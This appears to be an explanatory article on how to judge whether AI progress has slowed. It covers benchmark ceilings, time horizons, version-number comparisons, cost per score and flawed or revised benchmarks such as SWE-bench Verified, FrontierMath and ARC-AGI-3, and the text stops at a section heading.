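# Has AI progress slowed? How to judge it, and how to tell delayed releases from delayed capabilities

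## What do people mean when they say AI progress has slowed?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth in what AI systems can do. Since early 2024, researchers, journalists and investors have said several times that it has slowed or stalled, and others have disputed the claim each time. The two sides often measure different things. One person who says progress has slowed may be comparing the newest chatbot with the last one, while another may be thinking of the gain over a whole year, the wait for a promised product, the benefit to a business, or how results compare with an earlier prediction.

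In April 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took flattening test scores as a sign that the technology behind chatbots was nearing a plateau (*Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*). In November 2024 several news organisations reported that leading companies were gaining less from ever larger models, and that an unreleased OpenAI model, Orion, had disappointed its makers (Booth, 2024, *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*). When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, The New Yorker called it the latest product to suggest a stall (*What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, 2025). In November 2026 Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI concluded that scaling, which means making models bigger and training them on more data, is hitting limits, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). Ten days later *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities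 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities in its title were improving rapidly but also getting harder to measure.

### Models, assistants and tests

A model is the trained core of a modern AI system. It is a large set of numbers that a developer adjusts, using huge amounts of text and other data, until the system turns questions or instructions into useful output. One example is GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) that OpenAI released in March 2023. LLMs work mainly with text.

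An assistant is the product people talk to, such as ChatGPT, and it may pass a question to any of several models. People who judge progress by chatting can easily miss this. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in Willison (2025), pointed out that a question put to "GPT-5" sometimes reached the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst.

Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to train a model. It dominates the debate because model quality used to follow it closely. According to Booth, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that more data and computing power improved models in mathematically predictable ways, and OpenAI named such patterns "scaling laws" in 2020. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research nonprofit Epoch AI, told Booth that GPT-4 took about 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

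A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have sharply raised scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in December 2024. A score also depends on the harness, which is the software around the model during a test or task, including its tools, memory, instructions and the number of attempts it gets. Capability is therefore best understood as what a model can do with suitable tools, instructions and computing power. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date, and it can differ depending on whether unreleased models count.

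### Level, rate and change of rate

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures capability by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed with a given reliability, such as 50%. By Lee's account GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours. Suppose that in some later period the best models developed as follows (the figures are invented):

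| Year | Time horizon of the best model | Multiple of the year before | Hours added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | – |
| 1 | 4 hours | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 hours | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 | 12 |

In the table, capability rises every year, so it hasn't stalled. Progress has slowed if measured by the yearly multiple, which falls from four to three to two, but it has sped up if measured by the hours added each year, which rise from 3 to 8 to 12. Researchers usually compare multiples, or the time a horizon takes to double, because horizons have grown exponentially. METR's chart therefore uses a logarithmic scale, on which growth by a constant multiple appears as a straight line.

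A stall, a plateau or a wall means a rate close to zero. "Slowed" is a weaker word, meaning only that the rate has fallen, but showing this takes more data than people tend to bring. Two measurements give only one rate, so detecting a change takes at least three, and more when each is uncertain. Horizons are uncertain in this way. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The computer scientist Cal Newport was making a claim about a rate when he said in an interview on NSPR (2025), a Californian radio station, that progress after GPT-4 "got a lot flatter".

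The rate of progress can also fall sharply without users seeing anything they would call a stall. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A drop from tenfold to threefold would be a severe slowdown in the strict sense, but the best models would still handle tasks three times as long each year.

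People who say "scaling has stopped working" are talking about diminishing returns, which concern the gain per unit of computing power, not the pace of progress over time. The claim can be true in a year of fast progress. A developer may find that ten times the compute brings half the improvement it once did, and make up the difference with better methods. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, described something similar in October 2025. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year, and the article attributed that and similar gains to changes that largely did not need larger training runs.

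"Slowdown" can also mean a policy. In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Kahn (2026) writes about coordinating an AI slowdown, meaning one that companies would choose together. Such a choice would slow progress, but it would not be evidence that the technology had run into difficulty.

### From training to general release

Developers build a model over months, so people who ask when a capability "arrived" may mean any of several dates. The earliest is the end of pre-training, the long and expensive run in which the model learns from a vast body of data. The developer then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools, which is called post-training. Newport, quoted by the blog A Learning a Day in *What if AI doesn’t get much better than this?* (2025), compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Post-training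 can matter a great deal. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the original GPT-3 of May 2020 could barely follow instructions, and the versions that OpenAI later trained to do so led to ChatGPT.

Once a model works, the developer's staff may start using it, which is called internal deployment. Outside testers may get access at about the same time. METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025), and in the first half of 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The developer then opens the model to selected partners or customers in a limited release. General release is the date any customer can start using it. Developers do not always follow this order, stages can overlap, and some models never reach the public.

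Release lag is the time between when a model first exists in usable form and when it is generally released. A release delay is an increase in that lag, so the public waits longer for a model that already exists. A capability delay means the capability itself arrives later than the earlier trend or plan implied, even inside the company. A development pause is a deliberate halt to training, which also makes capability arrive later. From outside, all of these look the same for a while because no new model appears.

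The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 shows how far what the public sees can lag behind the most advanced AI. Obsolete points out that ChatGPT used technology that was nearly a year old, and that OpenAI already had a far more capable model. The public therefore saw two advances within a few months that had taken OpenAI much longer to make.

### Five claims

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months, and each model reaches all customers two months later. Each scores 10 points more than the last on a scale with no upper limit, and customers get more work done with each one. Forecasters correctly predicted the gain of 20 points a year. Nobody could say that progress has slowed in this case, but changing one feature at a time gives five different reasons to say so.

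**Each new release is a smaller step.** Suppose the developer instead finishes a model every three months, each 5 points better than the last. Each launch then brings half the gain, but the total over the year is still 20 points. Something close to this happened between the numbered GPT models. Epoch AI reports that the 50% time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The later step was smaller, but it took 29 months rather than 33, so the growth rate was about the same, at roughly 3.7-fold a year for the earlier step and 3.8-fold for the later one. Testing a claim about step size requires scores for successive models on the same tasks in comparable harnesses, and drawing any conclusion about speed from those scores also requires the dates.

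**Yearly gains are smaller.** Now suppose each model takes twelve months to finish and still brings 10 points. The yearly gain has halved, even though customers still wait two months for a finished model and benefit from it as before. If forecasters expected the longer training runs, their predictions are still correct too. Testing this kind of claim requires a series of measurements over years on a common scale, not just a comparison of two products. Epoch AI has built such a series by fitting a statistical model to about 40 benchmarks and 200 AI models. In simulated data, the method reliably detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months.

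**Releases come later.** The original developer still finishes a model every six months, but the wait before general release grows from two months to six. Customers who used to receive models in March and September get nothing between one September and the following July. After that ten-month gap, models arrive every six months again, each four months later than under the old schedule. Capability inside the company rises by 20 points a year throughout, as the forecasters predicted for finished models.

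A missed launch date is weak evidence for this, because the model may simply not be ready. In June 2024 Anthropic said that it would update Opus, its largest model, later that year. By November, Booth reports, its chief executive would no longer give a specific date, although the company had meanwhile updated its medium-sized model, Sonnet, twice and made it more capable than Opus. What would help is a record of when training ended, when staff began to use a model and how it scored then. Such records rarely leave the company. METR obtained some from Anthropic in 2026, including scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

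**Gains do not show up in real work.** Scores can rise as fast as expected while the people who use the models get little more done. Suppose a model's chance of getting each step of a ten-step job right rises from 90% to 95%. If errors are independent, its chance of finishing the job without a mistake rises from 35% to 60%. That is a large improvement, but a person still has to check every result. In an essay that Willison (2024) quotes, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl call this the capability-reliability gap and compare it to a food delivery app that works 80% of the time.

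Tests also leave out much of what people do at work. Lee observes that tasks in real workplaces are connected to other tasks and other people, and that it may be unclear what needs doing. In November 2026, METR asked models to do some work of this sort by designing new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Evidence on this claim has to come from experiments with people at work and from what firms produce. It will lag behind capability because people need time to change how they work.

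**Progress lags behind forecasts.** The developer still gains 20 points a year, but forecasters had predicted 30, so steady progress counts as a disappointment. Sevilla suspected something similar was behind the pessimism of late 2024. From talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, he gathered that they had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then.

Checking such a claim requires the forecast's original wording, its date and the quantity it predicted. In November 2026, two writers compared recent evidence with the same forecast, AI 2027, a scenario in which AI increasingly takes over AI research. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that it was far behind, because the tasks that AI could complete with 80% success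 in actual work at OpenAI and Google were less than a hundredth as long as the scenario implied. Both could be right, because Zvi looked at how fast Anthropic's models improve on well-defined tests, while Naam looked at how long a piece of real research a model can complete.

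## How should one release of an assistant be compared with the next?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, several publications used it to judge the whole field. The Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall, and Alex Wilkins reported in New Scientist that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown. Wilkins wrote that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4, but on many benchmarks by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Garrison Lovely collected these claims in Obsolete and argued that the comparisons were inconsistent, because journalists had compared GPT-4 with much older technology but were comparing GPT-5 with rivals released in the previous few months.

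### The choice of benchmarks

Lovely asked Wilkins which benchmarks he had in mind, and Wilkins named two. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 scored only a few points more. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. GPT-5 gained fewer points than GPT-4 on both benchmarks, but GPT-4's scores had left too little room for it to gain as many. On MMLU, even a perfect score would have added only 14 points, a third of the 42 that GPT-4 had gained. On HumanEval, GPT-5 made the larger improvement if one compares how much each model reduced the failure rate proportionally. GPT-4 cut it to a third of GPT-3's, and GPT-5 cut it to a fifth of GPT-4's.

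Epoch AI compared two pairs of models. For each pair, it looked for benchmarks that AI researchers had cited widely in the years between the two releases, especially ones on which the earlier model had struggled, and subtracted the earlier model's score from the later model's. Epoch calls this approach naive and says it was trying to capture "perceived progress". It found dramatic improvements in both comparisons.

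That result depends a good deal on which tests were selected. A test on which the older model does badly always leaves room for a large gain. Each pair of models also has its own set of tests, so there is no common scale for comparing the improvements. Epoch's comparison is good evidence against the view that GPT-5 hardly improved on GPT-4. It can't settle Wilkins's narrower claim that the improvement was smaller than the previous one, but neither can his own examples, which came from tests on which GPT-4 had already scored at least half.

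Epoch also could not obtain scores for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 on three of the newer tests, so it used a version from June 2023 for two of them and one from April 2024 for the third. It describes the resulting gains as a loose lower bound because it assumes that later versions were better. That assumption is doubtful for the June version, which now scores lower than the March version on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch estimates for each model from many benchmarks. The June version scores 121.9 and the March version 126.2, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

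Lovely's own comparisons are loose in a similar way. He reports that GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the programming problems in the SWE-bench Verified test, while GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 9.3% and GPT-5 Pro scored nearly 97%. Neither of the older models is the original GPT-4, and the mathematics comparison sets an ordinary flagship against the premium version of its successor. The differences are so large that more closely matched models would probably still show them, but a rate of progress calculated from these figures would be unreliable.

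METR's time horizon does put all the models on one scale. On Epoch's figures, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was somewhat smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lovely uses slightly different estimates: nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. These give gains of about 33-fold and 27-fold, and he accepts that they suggest a relative slowdown per version. He puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at 36 seconds, so the upgrade to GPT-4 that astonished ChatGPT's early users was about an eightfold gain. GPT-5, which people called a disappointment, improved on GPT-4 by more than three times that factor.

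### Why a version number is not a unit

A company chooses its models' version numbers, and the steps between whole numbers need not be equal. Going by Epoch AI's figures, training compute rose about 68-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only about threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations to train GPT-3. It estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

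Epoch has also judged that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, even though GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the ECI. If Epoch is right, GPT-5 was not a test of another huge increase in training, although some people treated it as one and concluded that the increase had helped little.

The releases also differ in how many intermediate models the public saw. It saw few before GPT-4, but between GPT-4 and GPT-5 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o, and the reasoning models o1 and o3. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the ECI, 23.8 points above GPT-4, but o3-pro had already reached 147.5 in June 2025, so customers had access to nearly nine tenths of the improvement two months before GPT-5 launched. Lovely points out that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, which it announced in December 2024. The step from GPT-4 to "GPT-5"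 would then have been about 21 points instead of 24, and the actual GPT-5 would have looked like a minor update.

When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, how big the improvement looked depended on which model a person had been using. People who switched from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o gained about 21 points, at least on questions that reached the full model, while those who already paid for o3 gained about 3. Both groups could describe the launch honestly, but only the o3 users' account would suggest that progress had stalled.

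### Small steps at a fast pace

The yearly gain is the average size of a step multiplied by the number of steps in a year. Reviewers of a new model judge the size of its step and rarely mention how many steps there have been lately. The table shows this calculation for the scores that Epoch AI published with data as of 1 September 2026. It includes only models that outscored every earlier model when released, and it counts each release day once, so it leaves out o1-preview, which OpenAI released on the same day as the slightly better o1-mini.

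| Period | New records | Average step (points) | Records per year | Gain per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023, 126.2) to o1-mini (September 2024, 136.6) | 5 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) | 5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026, 162.5) | 7 | 1.8 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

The average step grew by slightly more than a quarter between the first period and the second, while the yearly gain doubled. In the third period, the steps shrank by a third, but the yearly gain held steady because records came about every six weeks instead of every nine. A reviewer who tried each new leader in turn would have noticed only the smaller steps.

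The first row is the least secure because o1-mini alone accounted for 6.6 of its 10.5 points, while the four records before it averaged just under one point each. If the first period had ended with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, putting o1-mini in the second, the average step would have grown from about 1 point to 3.3 instead of hardly changing. The contrast between the second and third rows supports the argument better, because in both cases the steps became smaller after GPT-5 but the yearly gain did not fall in proportion.

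The gain from one release to the next is also too small for Epoch AI's scores to measure reliably. The 90% range around Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and its lead over the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, was 0.8. Epoch recalculates all the scores when it adds benchmarks and models, which can change a score by more than the typical gain between releases. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in one edition and 161.7 in the September edition. In an edition between those two, it scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, so Fable 5 did not hold the record in that edition. A comparison of two models should therefore use scores from the same edition.

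Frequent releases make each new model seem less impressive, even if progress continues at the same pace. Epoch found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, and that the 17 models that led after it stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. At 15 points a year, a successor that arrives after 352 days is 14 points better than the model it replaces, and one that arrives after seven weeks is 2 points better. People would call the 14-point gain a breakthrough but might not notice the 2-point gain.

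People overlook new features in the same way. When GPT-4 came out, it could take in text and images but produce only text. Lovely notes that by the time of GPT-5, assistants could also search the internet, run code, generate images and hold a spoken conversation. OpenAI had added these abilities between the two releases, so the launch of GPT-5 got little credit for them. GPT-5 also had more competitors. There was little else to compare GPT-4 with when it came out, but Lovely counted at least 136 newer models that outscored GPT-4 on a composite of benchmarks.

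By November 2026, companies were releasing leading models too close together for comparisons between them to show the pace of progress. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the frontier had "changed hands again" because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic and Google had released those models a day apart. The difference between the models' scores measures how far apart the two companies are, and even a precise figure would not show how fast models are improving.

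### Making a fair comparison

An evaluator should first choose an interval, compare the best model available at its start with the best at its end, and then do the same for the preceding interval of equal length. Starting from dates instead of product names avoids comparing a 29-month period with a seven-week one.

Applying the method to Epoch's September table, with years starting on 7 August, gives gains of 3.8 points in the year to August 2024, 20.0 in the year to GPT-5's release and 12.5 in the year after it. This looks more like a slowdown than the table above does. The middle year includes o1-mini and o1, the first reasoning models, which together added 12.7 points in about three months. The last year ends two months after the latest record, so it includes time spent waiting for the next model but not that model's gain. One release can add 6 points, so a single year is a short period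 to measure. On these figures, the year after GPT-5 was slower than the exceptional year before it, but much faster than the year to August 2024.

A claim about the frontier should be based on the strongest model on each date, whichever company made it. For a claim about one company's product, the models should be of the same grade, and here names are again misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scores 161.1 on the ECI, slightly less than the 161.7 of GPT-5.5 Pro from April. But the "Pro" models are a more powerful grade, so the lower score doesn't indicate a decline. Sol most resembles ordinary GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7, so it was an improvement of 2.4 points.

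The default or free model should be tracked separately from the strongest one. In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, whose name suggests quick answers, and it scores 143.6. GPT-5.5 Pro, released twelve days earlier, scores 18 points more, and at its recent rate the frontier takes well over a year to gain that much. Instant also scores 6 points below GPT-5, which was released the previous August. A user who tried GPT-5 at full strength in 2025 and Instant in 2026 could sincerely report that AI had got worse. For some purposes, such as estimating the effect of AI on schools, the default model may be the better one to measure, because it is what most people get. But comparing an earlier release's strongest model with a later release's default one doesn't show how either kind of model has progressed.

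A higher score also does not guarantee a better assistant. In *AI #197*, Zvi gave his opinion that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept using an older Claude model for most purposes.

Many models can spend more or less effort on the same question, so a fair comparison must also match effort. Companies offer settings with names such as "low", "high" and "max", but one model's "high" may involve far more work than another's. Defaults also change. According to TecAdmin, Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers and its default effort is high, while Epoch tested Claude Opus 4.6 both with and without reasoning. It is safer to match the number of tokens (the words or word fragments a model reads and writes), the time or the money spent. The ECI doesn't show how effort affects results, because Epoch assigns one score to each model. In its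 data, GPT-5 scores 150.0 at both medium and high effort.

The harness should be the same for both models, or at least equally good. Lovely reports that GPT-5 Pro scored nearly 97% on the mathematics problems without tools and 100% with them. On a harder test, the effect of tools could be larger than the difference between two models. Ideally, one independent tester would run both models, because companies choose the tests and conditions in their own launch tables. TecAdmin advises readers to treat the figures in those tables as claims.

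### Are the gains bought with more computing?

Price matters in these comparisons because companies may be reaching higher scores by letting models work longer on each answer, without the models being much better. That would weaken much of the evidence above. Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* makes this case with logic puzzles. The leading entry, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, cost $8.08 per attempt, and GPT-5.2 in second place cost $5.07. Gemini 3 Pro scored notably lower and cost $1.27, while o3, among the weakest, cost $0.40. The essay raises the same doubt about time horizons, which might grow because people let models run for longer.

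The puzzle costs are suggestive, but both the model and the effort setting vary across the list, so it cannot show how GPT-5.4 would have done on a budget of 40 cents, or whether o3 could have made good use of eight dollars. Splained acknowledges that extra time helps only if a model is reliable enough not to pile up errors. That reliability is part of what has improved.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, asked the question in a way that separates the two explanations: how has the price of reaching a given score changed? They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token on offer at the time, with prices from April 2024 onwards. Then they fitted this equation separately for each benchmark:

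log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time + error

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The β₁ term accounts for better scores costing more, and β₂ measures how the price of the same score changes over time. With natural logarithms and time in years, a β₂ of −2.3 means the price falls to a tenth each year.

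The main analysis kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Among those, the price of a given score on science and mathematics tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The price fell fastest for high scores, about 31-fold a year in the top band of the science test compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. With all models included, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. For SWE-bench Verified there were only 21 data points, too few to rule out the possibility that there had been no progress.

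Part of the decline comes from cheaper chips and companies undercutting one another, not from better models. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which carry less of a mark-up because anyone with suitable hardware can run them. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, they found that prices still fell by a factor of about three a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

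The same study supports the objection in one respect. Reaching a given score became cheaper, but the average cost of running a whole benchmark stayed level or rose, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. Some runs of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. Record scores therefore depend partly on spending, and a jump in the record overstates the gain for someone whose budget has not changed.

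Suppose last year's best model scored 70% on a test at a cost of $100, and this year's best scores 80% at a cost of $300. Running this year's models on a $100 budget would show how much of the gain came from the extra spending. If the best of them reaches 77%, then 7 of the 10 points came without extra spending and 3 came from tripling the budget. If it still reaches only 70%, the extra spending accounts for the whole gain, and the objection is correct for this test. The prices that Gundlach and colleagues found make this second outcome unlikely in general, because if last year's score now costs only $10 or $20, the rest of the $100 can go toward a higher one.

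The comparison should use the price of the finished task, not the price per token. Lovely puts the price of a million tokens at $37.50 for GPT-4 and $3.44 for GPT-5, an elevenfold drop. But a reasoning model that writes eleven times as many tokens before it answers will cost the same per question. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason they estimate slower price declines than an earlier study, which used token prices and found declines of up to a thousandfold a year.

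Companies have begun to report how much effort a model used along with its score. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The newer model took about half as long, so more time cannot explain its higher score. But these figures come from OpenAI's own simulations, and minutes are only a rough guide to computing power, since a company can make a model faster by giving it more chips. A cost per task for both models would address the doubt about computing power.

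## When does a flat benchmark score mean that capability is flat?

In April 2024 Gary Marcus examined whether language models were still improving as fast as before. OpenAI's chart for its new GPT-4 Turbo left out the older models, so he used a longer series of scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Scores rose steeply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, then barely moved in the thirteen months before GPT-4 Turbo. He took this as tentative evidence of diminishing returns.

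Marcus himself raised the main objection, that GPT-4's score had left little room for improvement, which statisticians call restriction of range. He thought the practical limit might be 95% rather than 100%, since benchmarks contain errors and a perfect score could mean that a model had memorised the answers. But his "gut sense" was that models had not yet reached the limit, so he considered the slowdown genuine.

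MMLU scores alone could not show whether capability was flat. Several models later passed 90%, and the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Harder tests left more room for scores to rise. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions from November 2023, GPT-4 scored 38.8%, and the best score listed in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is Grok 4's 87.7%. Models therefore improved greatly at difficult science questions while their MMLU scores rose by only a few points.

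### Ceilings and floors

A simple mathematical model shows how steady improvement can produce a flattening curve. Suppose an AI model has ability *a*, every question on a test has difficulty *d*, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

This is the logistic curve. The difference *a* − *d* is the log-odds of the score, or the logit in Gundlach and colleagues' price equation. Each extra unit multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7. At a score of 50%, the ratio is 1, and a gain of one unit raises it to 2.7, which brings the score to 73%. At 95%, the ratio is 19, and the same gain raises it to about 52, but the score rises only to 98%.

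The table shows an invented series of models whose capability rises by exactly one unit a year. The hard test is four units more difficult than the easy one.

| Year | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 73% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99% | 73% |

On the easy test alone, progress seems to nearly stop after year 4, because scores are close to the maximum. The hard test alone suggests almost no progress for two years and then a surge, because scores start near the minimum. The rate of improvement never changed, but neither curve shows this.

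On this scale, the rise in MMLU score from GPT-3's 44% to GPT-4's 86% was about two units. Another two units would have raised the score to 98%, so an equally large advance would have added only 12 points instead of 42. Marcus's chart would therefore have flattened even if progress had continued at the same rate. This does not prove that GPT-4 Turbo made such an advance, since its score was nowhere near 98%.

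Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which widens the range of ability they can measure, and a model can score 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test by guessing. Chance also matters more near the top. On a 500-question test, the last step in the easy column is about six questions, a difference that luck could easily produce.

### Faulty questions and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source software. A model receives a description of each problem and the code from before it was fixed, and hidden tests check the model's changes. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. This slow rise prompted OpenAI to look for causes in the test itself, in an audit reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

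The auditors took 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not. One test required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so correct repairs that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

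These percentages apply only to the 138 problems that were difficult for o3, but 59.4% of those is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody can solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score is about 84%, and the record of 80.9% was close to it. The six-month rise would be from about 90% to 97% if counted against only the other 418 problems. In log-odds, that is more than three times the improvement in the published scores.

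But models did solve some of the faulty problems, apparently because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to the software's release notes, which mentioned the detail missing from the problem description. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from some problems, and Google's model once did so when given only the problem's identification number.

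The faulty tests made progress look slower than it was, while the memorized answers made it look faster. Nobody outside the companies can work out how much each contributed, so the slow rise after 74.9% is poor evidence for or against a slowdown. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and is not a neutral judge of it, but Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in a later audit that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too.

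### A changed question set

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro then set a record of 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI.

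Astra's score comes from a different set of questions than the other three. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Of the 43 that remain, 2 are public and 41 count towards the score, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. Before the revision, a model could get no credit for a correct answer because the official answer was wrong. Scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

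We can put a rough upper limit on how much the revision contributed. The best model at launch scored 5% on the 48 private problems in the old set, which means it solved two or three. Even if it would also have solved all 12 of the problems that Epoch later corrected, which is an extremely generous assumption, it would have solved at most 15 of the 41 problems in the new set, or 37%. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solved problems could have become at most 30, or 73%. The revision therefore cannot account for most of the rise since July 2025, but it could account for more than half of the apparent jump from GPT-5.4 Pro to Astra.

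### A changed harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it takes compared with human players. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in another called the Provider Adapter.

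In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the history when it grew long. This difference between harnesses affected the score far more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", and 62.7% in the standard harness with reasoning set to maximum.

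Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported a similar effect with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead. Before that experiment, the official scores were 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for Sol. Anyone who took those scores as a measure of the models alone would have underestimated how well they could learn an unfamiliar game.

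A change of harness can also create a jump in scores. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including one that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later corrected, but the two scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That gain is 55 points rather than 92, which is still very large for a single release.

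Using the same harness throughout avoids this mistake, but it may hold back models trained to rely on features the harness lacks. ARC Prize now reports results from both the standard harness, to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter, to show what each model can do with the features its developer designed.

### How common is saturation?

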